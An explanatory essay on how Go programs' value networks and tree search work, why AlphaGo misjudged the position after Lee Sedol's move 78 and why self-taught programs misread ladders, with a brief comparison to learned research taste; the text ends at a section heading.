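# Confident misjudgments by superhuman Go programs and what they imply for learned research judgment

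## What does a Go value network learn, and why compare it with research judgment?

Go is a two-player board game that the best computer programs have played better than any human since 2017. These programs look ahead through possible continuations and use a neural network, called a value network, to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. The value network is very accurate on the great majority of positions in ordinary play, but it is badly wrong on a few kinds of position, and a program can report near-certain victory shortly before it loses. A blind spot here means a recognisable class of positions that a program consistently misjudges. Blind spots in Go are of interest beyond the game because scientists, and the AI systems that now take part in research, also depend on a learned sense of what will work.

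### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Black goes first. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. A group is a single stone or several stones of one colour that connect along the lines (diagonal neighbours do not connect), and each empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari.

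A group is permanently safe if it has two eyes. An eye is an empty point or small empty area that the group encloses. An enemy stone played inside a one-point eye has no liberties, so the move is suicide unless it takes the group's last liberty. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one eye by filling the liberties outside it and then playing into the eye. This fails against two separate eyes because whichever eye the opponent enters first, the other still provides a liberty. Players call a group with two eyes "alive" and a group that its owner can no longer save "dead". When two opposing groups lie side by side and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

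Some captures could repeat forever. White takes one black stone, Black takes one white stone back, and the board returns to its earlier state. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. Most rule sets also include a superko rule, which forbids any return to an earlier state of the board (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*).

The game ends when one player resigns or both pass in succession. Under the scoring most programs use, a player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. White receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, whereas the usual computer rules score the board automatically.

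Because of how Go is scored, whether a large group lives or dies is decisive. If Black captures a group of 40 white stones and keeps the space, those 40 points pass from White to Black. That changes the margin by 80 points, and games between strong players are often won by fewer than ten. Judging who is ahead therefore requires knowing which groups will live.

### Two networks and a search

A computer could in principle settle any Go position by playing out every continuation, but in practice there are far too many. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) roughly estimates that Go has 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. By these estimates, the number of possible games has about 360 digits for Go and about 124 for chess.

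The paper introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which reduced the problem with two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, so the program can ignore most moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop looking ahead long before the game ends. AlphaGo's successors combine these into one network with two outputs, but the names remain useful for the two jobs.

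Both networks are surprisingly good by themselves. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs and professionals played online, and it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with a strong policy network, and it used about one fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

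Tree search (in full, Monte Carlo tree search) joins the two networks. To choose one move, the program repeats a short cycle:

1. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree of continuations that it has examined so far. At each position it follows the move with the highest selection score.
2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
3. The network evaluates the new position once. The policy output gives probabilities for the moves that could follow, and the value output gives an estimate of the winner.
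4. The program carries that estimate back up the path and updates the average value and the visit count of every move along it.

Each cycle is one visit. After a set number of visits, the program plays the move it has visited most often. Visit counts are more reliable than averages, since a move with only three visits may have a high average by luck.

The selection score in the first step carries the name PUCT. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version that the program KataGo uses, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

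PUCT(m) = V(m) + k × P(m) × √N / (1 + N(m))

Here m is a candidate move, and V(m) is the average value of the positions that the search has examined after m. P(m) is the probability that the policy network gave to m before any search. N(m) is the number of visits to m, N is the total number of visits to all candidate moves, and k is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo. The first term favours moves that have led to positions with high values. The second favours moves that the policy network rated as likely and that the search has visited little.

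An invented example shows the balance, with V read as a chance of winning. After 100 visits, move A has a policy probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55. Its score is 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.60 × 10/81, or about 0.63. Move B has a probability of 0.05, three visits and an average value of 0.50. Its score is 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.05 × 10/4, or about 0.64, so the next visit goes to B. If B's average stays at 0.50, its score then drops to 0.61 and the search returns to A. Move C has a probability of 0.001 and no visits. Its bonus is only 0.011, and KataGo gives an unvisited move a starting value somewhat below that of the position before it. A search of a few hundred visits may therefore never try C, however good the move is.

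The same cycle covers the opponent's turns, with the sign of the value reversed. The program therefore models its opponent as a copy of itself, predicting the replies that its own policy network rates as likely and its own value network rates as good for the opponent. This model is excellent for an opponent that plays in a similar style, but it may not be for one that plays differently.

As a further safeguard, at step three AlphaGo also played the new position to the end with fast, crude moves and averaged the result with the value network's estimate. In tests by Silver and colleagues, this equal mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other combinations. Later programs dropped these playouts and rely on the value network alone, except where the search reaches the end of the game. Further search then adds more of the network's estimates to the average, and it corrects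 a wrong estimate only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

### What the value output is fitted to

A perfect evaluation of a Go position would give the result under perfect play by both sides. Nobody can compute that for Go, so there are no correct answers to train on. Silver and colleagues instead trained their value network to predict the result when the program's own policy network plays both sides from that position. This result often matches the result under perfect play, but it can differ.

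The first attempt trained the network on the results of human games. It failed because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took just one position from each. This brought the two errors close together, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

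Self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, soon replaced human games entirely. The current network, guided by tree search, plays both sides of a game. For each position s the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π(m), and after the game it adds the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move at s went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, state the loss of the first self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, for a single position. With the average over positions written out, it is:

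L(θ) = average over s of [ (v(s) − z)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) ] + w‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the distance between the value output v(s) and the game's final result. The second term, a sum over all legal moves, pulls the policy output p(m) towards the search's visit shares, so that the network learns to predict the search's output without searching. The last term, with a small constant w, keeps the parameters from growing large. KataGo measures the value output's error slightly differently and adds some extra terms, but the target is still the game's result. The improved network then plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

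The squared error is averaged over positions from self-play, so it is lowest when v(s) equals the mean result of the self-play games that pass through positions the network treats as alike. If the player to move won 80 of 100 such games, the best output is 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1, which a program displays as an 80% chance of winning. This percentage estimates how often the player to move wins when copies of the program play each other. If a group is in danger but neither copy ever attacks it, its owner wins those games, and the network learns that the group is safe.

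Rare positions also contribute very little to the average loss. KataGo's main training run in Wu's paper used about 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, so a class that makes up one position in a million would supply about 241 of them. Even if the network were as wrong as possible on every one, expecting +1 where the result was −1, the class would add only four millionths to the average loss, so a network can have an excellent loss and still judge that class very badly.

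A value network's errors can also change which positions it trains on. Early in the training of ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, the network overestimated White's chances. Black therefore resigned too soon, the stored games became less varied, and the network risked reinforcing its own mistake. Tian and colleagues addressed this by training on equal numbers of Black wins and White wins.

The final result gives the network little information, because a game of several hundred moves yields only one win or loss and doesn't show which part of the board decided it. Wu, KataGo's developer, therefore also trained it to predict which player would own each intersection at the end, which gives the network feedback on where on the board its judgment was wrong. To broaden the range of training positions, he also starts about 14% of self-play games, according to Tseng and colleagues, from chosen positions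 that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. However, someone has to know of a kind of position before they can add it.

### The programs and their strength

AlphaGo, in the form that became famous in 2016, began from human games and improved through self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and the following spring it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The later programs taught themselves:

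- AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random moves with nothing but the rules and surpassed AlphaGo.
- ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open reimplementation of the same method. It reached superhuman strength after nine days of training on 2,000 graphics processors.
- Leela Zero is another open version, for which, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes, a community of volunteers donated the computing time.
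- KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, and it has since become the strongest open-source Go program.

The difference in origin matters when one of these programs fails. AlphaGo's policy network started with human habits, while the self-taught programs got theirs from self-play and from whatever their designers built in. But all of these programs, including AlphaGo, learned their value estimates from self-play.

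KataGo is the usual subject for experiments because anyone can download it and set its number of visits. With one visit it does not search and plays the move that its policy network prefers. Wang and colleagues estimated the Elo rating of a 2022 version at different settings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, with 230 points corresponding to about 79%. Without search, the network's rating was about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits per move it was about 3,063, within the top 500 players in the world. Beyond 128 visits KataGo was superhuman, and at 512 its rating of about 4,500 was more than 600 points above the best human's.

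Tseng and colleagues estimate that a newer network, from December 2023, becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. Its estimated rating at that point was 3,951, which is 74 points above the highest rating any human had reached. The margin is narrow, since a 74-point advantage means winning roughly 60% of games. Sixty-four visits is also very little search compared with the roughly 80,000 per move that ELF OpenGo used when it won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

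These ratings are indirect estimates, since no top professional played the 2023 network at 64 visits. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins, assumed it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's strength. They acknowledge that 20 wins out of 20 only support a win rate of at least about 83% at the usual level of statistical confidence. The exact threshold depends on the 90% assumption, but the conclusion hardly does, because the margins at higher settings are so wide.

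The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is nearly true among players who are all trying to play good Go. "Superhuman" in this sense describes average results against such players, so a program can have a superhuman rating and still misjudge a kind of position that they almost never create.

### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge, before doing the work, which problems, ideas and experiments will prove worthwhile. A scientist who has it drops most ideas untested, much as a Go program abandons most lines without playing them to the end. In Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the machine-learning researcher Eric Jang explains the value network by comparing it to human players, who can glance at a board and know within seconds that they are probably going to lose.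 On Jang's account, experience has condensed a huge number of possible continuations into one quick estimate. An experienced scientist's reaction to a proposal seems similar, because it draws on years of successful and failed projects to predict how this one will end. Dwarkesh also describes taste as a weakness of AI in research, reporting that language models could already implement and run experiments well but struggled to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends. The comparison with a value network is attractive because both taste and the network quickly estimate how unfinished work will turn out, and both learn to do so from past outcomes. It also raises a doubt about how well taste can judge novel directions, meaning lines of research unlike those the scientist has learned from. These may lie outside a scientist's experience, just as positions that self-play never reaches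 lie outside KataGo's.

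## What did AlphaGo get wrong after Lee Sedol's move 78?

AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 13 March 2016, after Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board. AlphaGo had already won the match by taking the first three games, and it was ahead in this one too. Its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high for several moves after the game had begun to shift in Lee's favor.

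### The wedge and the nine moves after it

Lee, playing White, took territory along the edges and in the corners. This let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework across the top and centre, which Lee began to invade at move 40. By move 77, AlphaGo had nearly surrounded several white stones in the centre, and most commentators thought Lee was losing.

Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones to keep them apart. The diagram shows the centre of the board just after it, with X for Black, O for White and W for the wedge. Players name a point by its column letter (skipping I) and its row number, so the wedge is at L11.

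```
      H  J  K  L  M  N  O  P  Q
13    .  .  O  .  .  X  O  .  .
12    .  .  .  .  X  X  O  .  .
11    .  .  X  W  X  O  X  O  O
10    X  .  a  b  .  O  X  X  X
 9    .  O  .  X  .  O  .  .  .
```

The wedge has two liberties, L12 above it and L10 below. Black could have put it in atari at once by playing L10 (marked b). AlphaGo instead played K10 (marked a) at move 79, which left both liberties open. White played M10, Black gave atari from above at L12, and White ignored it and played K12. Black then tried to contain White's central stones from below with N8 and P8. White pushed along the ninth row with O9 and P9, and Black blocked at Q9 with move 87. Black captured the wedge stone four moves later, but by then White's central stones were breaking out and Lee was taking the lead.

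Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that day that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but realised this only on move 87, NPR (2016) reported. He explained that he meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". The delay was eight moves, four by each side. When KataGo loses to a ring of stones, its estimate stays wrong for much longer.

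The loss alone doesn't prove that AlphaGo's 70% estimate was wrong, because a program whose 70% estimates are accurate still loses three such games in ten. The timing of the mistake is better evidence. If Hassabis was right to place it at move 79, the positions between then and move 87 were already worse for Black than the network's output indicated.

After the estimate dropped, AlphaGo played a run of very bad moves, up to about move 101. 9to5Google quoted a plausible explanation from Mile Gu, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, so when every sensible move has a low chance, it tends to pick moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct answer. Lee found the correct answers, and AlphaGo resigned at move 180.

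### Does the wedge work against best play?

Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called the wedge a divine move. Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated on DeepMind's broadcast, called it "really brilliant", according to Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game and concluded that the move didn't work.

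Other professionals agreed, according to verdicts that members of the Go forum Life in 19x19 collected in the thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016). Kim Myungwan and Zhang Dongyue both looked for a way for White to succeed after Black's atari at L10, but found none. Cho Hyeyeon also wrote that the wedge failed. An Younggil published what he considered Black's best line, which starts at L10 and requires Black to protect against a cut three moves later. One analysis that a member passed on was more favorable to White. In it, Lee gives up on a full rescue, reduces Black's territory at the top by about ten points and gains about fifteen on the right, which leaves him behind but still in the game.

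Gu Li and Ke Jie, another top Chinese player, were also rumoured to have found variations that favoured White. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon cited recorded commentaries in which both players discussed the wedge without considering L10. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that the wedge works against the best reply.

At the press conference, Lee said that he could find no other move than 78 and that the praise for it puzzled him. In 2019, according to AFP, he attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to a "tricky" move.

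Analysis by later programs mostly supports the professionals. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a service that analyses games with KataGo, found that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead as Black after move 78. KataGo has its own blind spots, so this result would be less convincing alone, but it matches what human analysts concluded four years earlier.

In 2018, a Go enthusiast gave a small version of Leela Zero the position before the wedge, and it put Black's chances above 80%. It searched about five million look-ahead steps for White without ever examining the wedge. With the wedge on the board, it chose the same reply as AlphaGo at move 79, even after a million steps. It first departed from AlphaGo's play at move 83, and when it played both sides from there, Black won. This suggests that move 79 was a mistake but not yet a losing one, and that AlphaGo's later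 moves contributed to its loss, though a single continuation by a small network isn't enough to confirm this. The experiment also shows that a program that had never trained on human games could make the same choices as AlphaGo.

### Did AlphaGo overlook the move or misvalue the position?

A program overlooks a move when its search never examines it, and misvalues a position when the search reaches it but the value network scores it wrongly. A wider search can find an overlooked move, but if the value network is faulty, it may only collect more wrong scores. The decisive consequence may also have been too many moves ahead for the search to reach.

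The evidence that AlphaGo overlooked the wedge is a widely repeated figure of 1 in 10,000 for the chance of that move. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* gives the same figure for move 78 and for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game two, an unconventional play that helped it win, which suggests that the shared figure isn't a mix-up. An earlier, second-hand report also supports the figure for move 78. A forum member called Uberdude, writing in the same discussion as Solomon, said that Hassabis had put the chance of the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000 in an interview. Uberdude guessed that the number came from the policy network, which seems likely. Because the figure is round, it doesn't show that the two moves were equally improbable.

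With a probability that low and KataGo's constant, the PUCT bonus for an unvisited move after 100,000 visits to the alternatives would be only 1.1 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.035. AlphaGo used a different constant, but its search would still rarely examine the wedge unless the alternatives looked only slightly better. AlphaGo therefore probably chose its moves up to 77 without considering the wedge.

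Giving the wedge a low probability may not have been much of an error if Black can refute it. A low probability also doesn't always keep a move out of the search, since AlphaGo found and played move 37 despite rating it unlikely. If AlphaGo's search did try the wedge before Lee played it, the values it found were evidently too low for it to explore the move much further.

The low probability also doesn't directly explain move 79, because the wedge was already on the board and every line in the search started from it. Uberdude suggested an indirect effect. The program can reuse its earlier analysis of moves it rated as likely, so an unlikely move leaves it with less to build on. Another member, yoyoma, posted a chart showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79 and longer on move 87, so the program apparently did not take extra time just because a move was unexpected.

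AlphaGo's search most likely examined its best reply, L10, but wrongly preferred K10, which would be an error of evaluation. DeepMind has not published the probability that the policy network gave L10, but a network trained to predict human moves would probably not have put it near zero. L10 is an atari, one of the first things even a beginner tries, and two members of the forum said it was their first or second instinct. Seeing why L10 works is harder, and An admitted that he had missed it while watching the game.

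AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for several moves, which also suggests that the value network was at fault. AlphaGo searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position further into the fight, but its estimate did not collapse until move 87. If it had only missed one move, its estimate should have dropped as the consequences appeared on the board. A value network that misjudged this whole kind of position would explain the delay.

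David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, later described this as a familiar problem. According to Hsu (2020), a summary of an interview with Silver, AlphaGo had "holes" that showed up in roughly one game in five. Silver also called them delusions and said they could last for tens of moves. His account is good evidence that AlphaGo had recurring evaluation errors, but it doesn't prove that the value network was solely responsible in game four. Hassabis's 70% could be the network's score for a single position or an average over the whole search, and an average would also depend on which moves the search examined.

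Errors of search depth are harder to separate from errors in the value network. A horizon effect is a mistake that occurs when a search stops just before a decisive event. In the forum discussion, yoyoma argued that AlphaGo's mistake was a horizon effect, because its estimate did not fall until move 87, and that more thinking at move 79 would probably not have helped. A search from move 79 would have had to look about eight moves further along the right line to reach what the search at move 87 found. But the necessary depth depends on the value network. If the network's estimates had reflected early in that line that White's stones could escape, a much shallower search would have found the danger.

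Another member, Robert Jasiek, blamed the search method. He argued that Monte Carlo tree search samples some continuations and leaves gaps, whereas a careful player would check every serious variation in a local fight. Uberdude replied that human reading has gaps too. Jasiek still identified a real limitation, because AlphaGo had no separate procedure for proving that a group was dead. Further sampling was the only check on the value network's judgment of the central stones.

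DeepMind's fullest known comment on the cause came from Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, who discussed move 79 in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. Forum members summarised the talk in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by wineandgolover. Huang's slide listed two possible causes: a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree, or a weakness of the value network, with too few similar positions in its training set. The slide did not indicate which was responsible, and both may be true.

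### How a refutable move could win

AlphaGo was not a perfect player, so it could lose to a move that fails against the best reply. If wedges like Lee's almost never came up in self-play, its value network had little training in judging the positions that follow. Its search also assumed that White would play like AlphaGo, so it could underestimate a continuation that AlphaGo itself would rarely play.

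Black could also easily go wrong. Several replies to the wedge looked reasonable, and the best one required accurate moves afterwards. White had little to lose, because Lee believed he was already losing and the quieter options would have left him behind. Solomon at first suspected a clever trick but withdrew the suggestion, reasoning that the wedge was probably White's best move anyway.

### What DeepMind fixed and what one game shows

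According to the forum's summary of the Leiden talk, Huang said the latest version of AlphaGo found the correct response to move 78. The member who wrote the summary thought the team had mostly just continued the training. Solving this position is encouraging, but the new version could still have misjudged others. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained in the network, and DeepMind had no easy way to find out.

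AlphaGo's weaknesses were hard to find through internal tests partly because it improved by playing itself, so its opponent had the same blind spots. Silver pointed to self-play as an explanation after game four, beSUCCESS reported. NPR noted that the programmers were not strong enough players to find the weaknesses either. Other Go programs were too weak to test it well, since the version that Silver and colleagues described had won 99.8% of its games against them.

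DeepMind's longer-term answer was AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself entirely through self-play. Silver said, in Hsu's summary, that the team developed it partly to get rid of these holes. Before that, around the new year of 2017, a stronger AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. If it had still had a one in five chance of losing each game, the chance of winning all 60 would have been less than one in 600,000, so the team had clearly made progress. But 60 straight wins are also statistically compatible with a loss rate of almost 5%. In 2019 Lee said that a similar bug still occurred in Fine Art, a Chinese program that could give human opponents a two-stone head start and rarely lose. "But when it loses, it loses in a strange way," he said in Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires*.

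Five games are too few to estimate how often AlphaGo failed. With one loss, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to above 70%. Silver's estimate of one game in five is more informative because it came from the team's own testing before the match, and it led him to predict the 4–1 score correctly. Game four shows that a program strong enough to beat Lee in four games could misjudge a position that professionals could analyse correctly within a day, but it doesn't show which component failed. Finding out would require running the same version on the position after move 78, comparing its values for K10 and L10, and checking whether more search changed its choice. Outside researchers can't do this because DeepMind never released that version.

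The final game showed how hard it was to recognise such an error during play. At moves 58 and 59, AlphaGo let one of its own groups die when it could apparently have saved it. Fan, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, examined the program's data in *Challenge Match*, his commentary for DeepMind, and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The estimate rose above 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144. Silver later recalled that the team had been sure this was another delusion, and had realised only in the last few moves that the estimate was right.

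## Why did self-taught programs misread ladders, and what else do they misjudge?

A ladder is a forced chase across the board. Each attacking move leaves the defender's group with one liberty, and the defender can only extend it by one stone, until the group runs out of room or connects to a friendly stone. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but programs that taught themselves Go still misread them after surpassing every human player. Ladders are easier to study than the position after Lee Sedol's wedge, because a person can work out the right answer by hand and several of the programs are public.

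### A chase that depends on one distant stone

The ladder below comes from xela's test of Leela Zero in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19. X is Black and O is White. The numbers give the order of play, and White plays the odd-numbered moves.

```
     C  D  E  F  G  H  J  K
7    .  .  .  .  7  .  .  .
6    .  .  .  3  6  8  9  .
5    X  O  O  2  4  5  .  .
4    X  X  O  X  1  .  .  .
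3    .  O  X  O  .  .  .  .
2    .  X  X  O  .  .  .  .
```

White 1 leaves the black stone at F4 with one liberty. Black extends to F5, which gives the group two liberties, and White 3 removes one of them. The same exchange repeats one step further along. After move 9 the black group again has one liberty, at H7, and the staircase continues towards the upper right. If nothing blocks the staircase, White captures the whole group, so Black should give up the first stone and play elsewhere.

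In a second version of the position, Black has a stone at Q16, near the opposite corner. The chase reaches it at move 42, when Black plays Q15 and connects. The group now has four liberties and escapes, while White's chasing stones are full of weaknesses. The stone at Q16, twelve rows away, made White's first move a serious mistake. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker.

A person can read this by following the diagonal, since neither side has a sensible alternative along the way. A network has to carry information about Q16 to G4. Most Go networks are convolutional, meaning each layer updates every point using only the points right next to it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) explains that the layers usually come in blocks of two, so information travels at most two points per block. The stone at Q16 therefore cannot affect the network's judgment of G4 until about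 the sixth block. The network must also have learned which distant stones matter, because many stones near the diagonal make no difference.

### How well self-taught programs learned ladders

The original AlphaGo did not have to learn ladders because its input included the result of a ladder search, according to a passage from its paper that a forum member quotes in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. AlphaGo Zero received only the positions of the stones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero's games showed the fundamentals of life and death after 19 hours of a three-day training run. They were surprised that it came to understand ladders only "much later in training". They don't report a test of its ladder reading, so the paper doesn't show how well it handled ladders by the end.

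Tian and colleagues measured this for ELF OpenGo. They collected 100 games containing ladders from an online server where an early version of their program played, and took the decisive ladder position from each. They rotated and reflected each position to produce eight versions of it. They then recorded how often networks from different stages of training made the ladder mistake, using either 1,600 or 6,400 visits per move.

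The mistake rate rose and fell sharply during training. Ladder play generally improved while the training step size stayed constant, got worse when the team reduced it, and then recovered. Quadrupling the visits generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training, and Tian and colleagues concluded that it never fully mastered ladders. Because they selected positions where a ladder was decisive, the mistake rate doesn't measure how often ELF OpenGo went wrong in ordinary games.

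The program won all 20 of its games against professionals despite these mistakes. In some of the games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and Tian and colleagues give ladders as an example of the weaknesses behind such drops. The professionals gained an advantage in those games but could not keep it to the end.

Leela Zero's errors changed as its networks grew. xela tested seven of the networks, allowing 2,000 visits per position. Each network judged the working ladder and the broken one from both the attacker's and the defender's side.

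| Network | Blocks | Working ladder | Broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | wrong | right |
| 57 and 91 | 5 and 6 | right | right |
| 116, 157 and 173 | 10, 15 and 20 | right | wrong |
| 258 | 40 | right | right |

Network 45 already played well enough to challenge strong amateurs, but it often chased from the wrong side when reading the ladder. Even with a million search visits, it missed the right move because it spent almost 968,000 of them on another move. The three middle-sized networks instead examined a few steps of the broken ladder, evaluated the position as if the ladder worked, and stopped. Their search had become more selective as their judgment improved, but their judgment was not yet accurate enough to justify searching so little. The largest network gave the right answers without reading the ladder.

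Network 91 also badly misjudged a position while reading the working ladder. White could capture 22 black stones with the next move, but the network's value output still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After the capturing move, the output switched to 100% for White. A search that stopped just before that move would have used the wrong value.

These are only two basic positions, so the 40-block network's success could reflect familiarity with common corner patterns. Another forum member, Dave Sigaty, found a failure in a later network, number 266. After White started the working ladder, Sigaty had Black place a new ladder breaker in the upper right. White now had to deal with the threatened escape, but the network preferred a local reply that did not restore the ladder. In 1.3 million visits, it examined Black's escape only three times. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, the network's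 estimate of White's chances fell within about 2,000 visits. The search could detect the danger once it examined the escape, but the policy output gave that move such a low probability that the search rarely tried it. A 15-block KataGo network, half as deep as many later ones, handled the same position correctly in 252 visits.

### Why ladders are hard to learn

Announcing the ELF OpenGo results, Facebook AI Research (2019) suggested that the program learns ladders by brute force, needing more training for each extra length. It also blamed tree search, which is unlikely to choose every correct move in a long sequence even if each one has a high probability. If the search chose each path independently, a 95% chance of the correct move at each of 42 steps would give it about a 12% chance of getting through the whole ladder. Tree search does better than this because it returns to promising lines,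 and some of Leela Zero's smallest networks did read the full ladder within 2,000 visits. But a ladder that appears only deep inside another variation may receive far fewer visits.

Du's experiments on a 40-block Leela Zero network support part of the brute-force explanation. Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. The policy output gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network had clearly learned something about distant stones. However, it judged ladders much less well when the part already on the board was unusually short or long. Du attributes the problem with long ones to the training games, which contain few examples because good players almost never play ladders out.

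Du also found where the network stored much of this information. Each block passes on 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point of the board. Du copied a single channel's values in the first five blocks from a position with a breaker into the matching position without one. This moved the policy output about 80% of the way towards its answer for the position with the breaker. The channel served ladders running in one diagonal direction, and the other directions appeared to have their own channels. The first channel responded in the same way even when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The network had therefore learned a reusable signal for certain distant stones rather than just memorising whole positions, but it had not learned a general procedure for reading ladders.

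Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks are poorly suited to the task. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested this by comparing two ten-block networks. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of three of the convolutional ones. In a transformer block, every point can draw on information from every other point in a single step. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players.

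The team then collected 1,655,000 ladder patterns from human games, half ending in escape and half in capture. They froze each network and trained only a small new output to predict whether the defender would escape. In this method, called probing, the new output can succeed only if the frozen network already contains useful information about ladders.

| Network | Correct on 166,500 test ladders |
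|---|---|
| Convolutional blocks only | 59.15% |
| Convolutional and transformer blocks | 80.01% |

The convolutional network's result looks poor, since always predicting escape would score 50% on a balanced test, but the scoring was strict. The output ran from −1 for capture to +1 for escape, and Ju and colleagues counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong, even if it had the correct sign. The gap of 21 percentage points is still good evidence that architecture matters, because the training games were the same. The transformer blocks improved general playing strength much less, raising the win rate against a set of KataGo networks from 53.6% to 60.9%.

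Architecture is only part of the explanation, since the better network still failed on one ladder in five. Small convolutional networks can learn to identify ladders over distances of about ten points when that is their only task. Normal training doesn't teach ladders directly, and few appear on the board. Both of Ju and colleagues' networks learned from human games, so the experiment doesn't show how much transformer blocks would help a program that learned from self-play.

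### KataGo's ladder solver

Wu avoided the problem in KataGo by using hand-written code to work out which groups the opponent can capture in a ladder, and giving the network the results before it evaluates a position. Searching a ladder is a much smaller task than searching the whole game, because the attacker must threaten capture on every move and the defender has few possible replies.

The results go into the network's input as four grids of yes-or-no values. Three mark the stones a ladder could capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks moves that would catch an enemy group in a ladder. The network no longer has to compute whether the ladder works, but it still has to evaluate whether capturing the group is worth a move.

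Wu measured the benefit of the ladder input only in combination with other Go-specific additions, such as liberty counts and marks for groups that are certainly safe. A version without any of them was about 160 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computation, and KataGo reached that version's strength with 1.55 times less training. The ladder input alone could have a much smaller effect.

KataGo's good ladder play therefore shows that a network can use a correct answer when given one, but it is not evidence that self-play eventually teaches a program to read ladders. The remedy was also possible only because players already knew about ladders and could define them exactly, and because a short program could solve them. Wu's definition covers captures in which every attacking move leaves the group with one liberty. It does not directly help with a slower chase in which the group keeps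 two liberties, or with a cyclic group that the opponent surrounds gradually.

### Large groups, corner sequences and mirror Go

Very large capturing races are similarly difficult. The network must compare the liberties of two groups that may stretch across the board, and a mistake of one liberty can reverse the result. KataGo's download page *Extra Networks* warns that a six-block network from April 2025 may be unusually weak in such races and with very large groups, because it has too few layers to take in the whole board. The page says Go networks in general are weak here but gives no error rate.

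Counting liberties is also less simple than it sounds. A comment under Du's article, apparently by Wu, explains that strong players count the moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two empty points next to it may take three moves to capture, because the opponent must first make a protective move. The comment also cites positions in which Leela Zero failed to recognise that a large group was one move from capture. Wu thinks the network learns many overlapping rules of thumb that nearly always work but may be wrong in rare combinations.

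Players have reported that programs also have trouble with two other kinds of play, but the evidence is mostly informal and lacks the measured error rates available for ladders. The Flying Dagger is a corner sequence with many long branches that became popular after strong programs appeared. One inaccurate move can lose the corner, so a program may reject a good branch before reading it far enough. In mirror Go, one player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board's centre. A program that models its opponent as playing the way it does doesn't predict that the copying will continue, and may wait too long to break the symmetry.

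### Checking a network against exact answers

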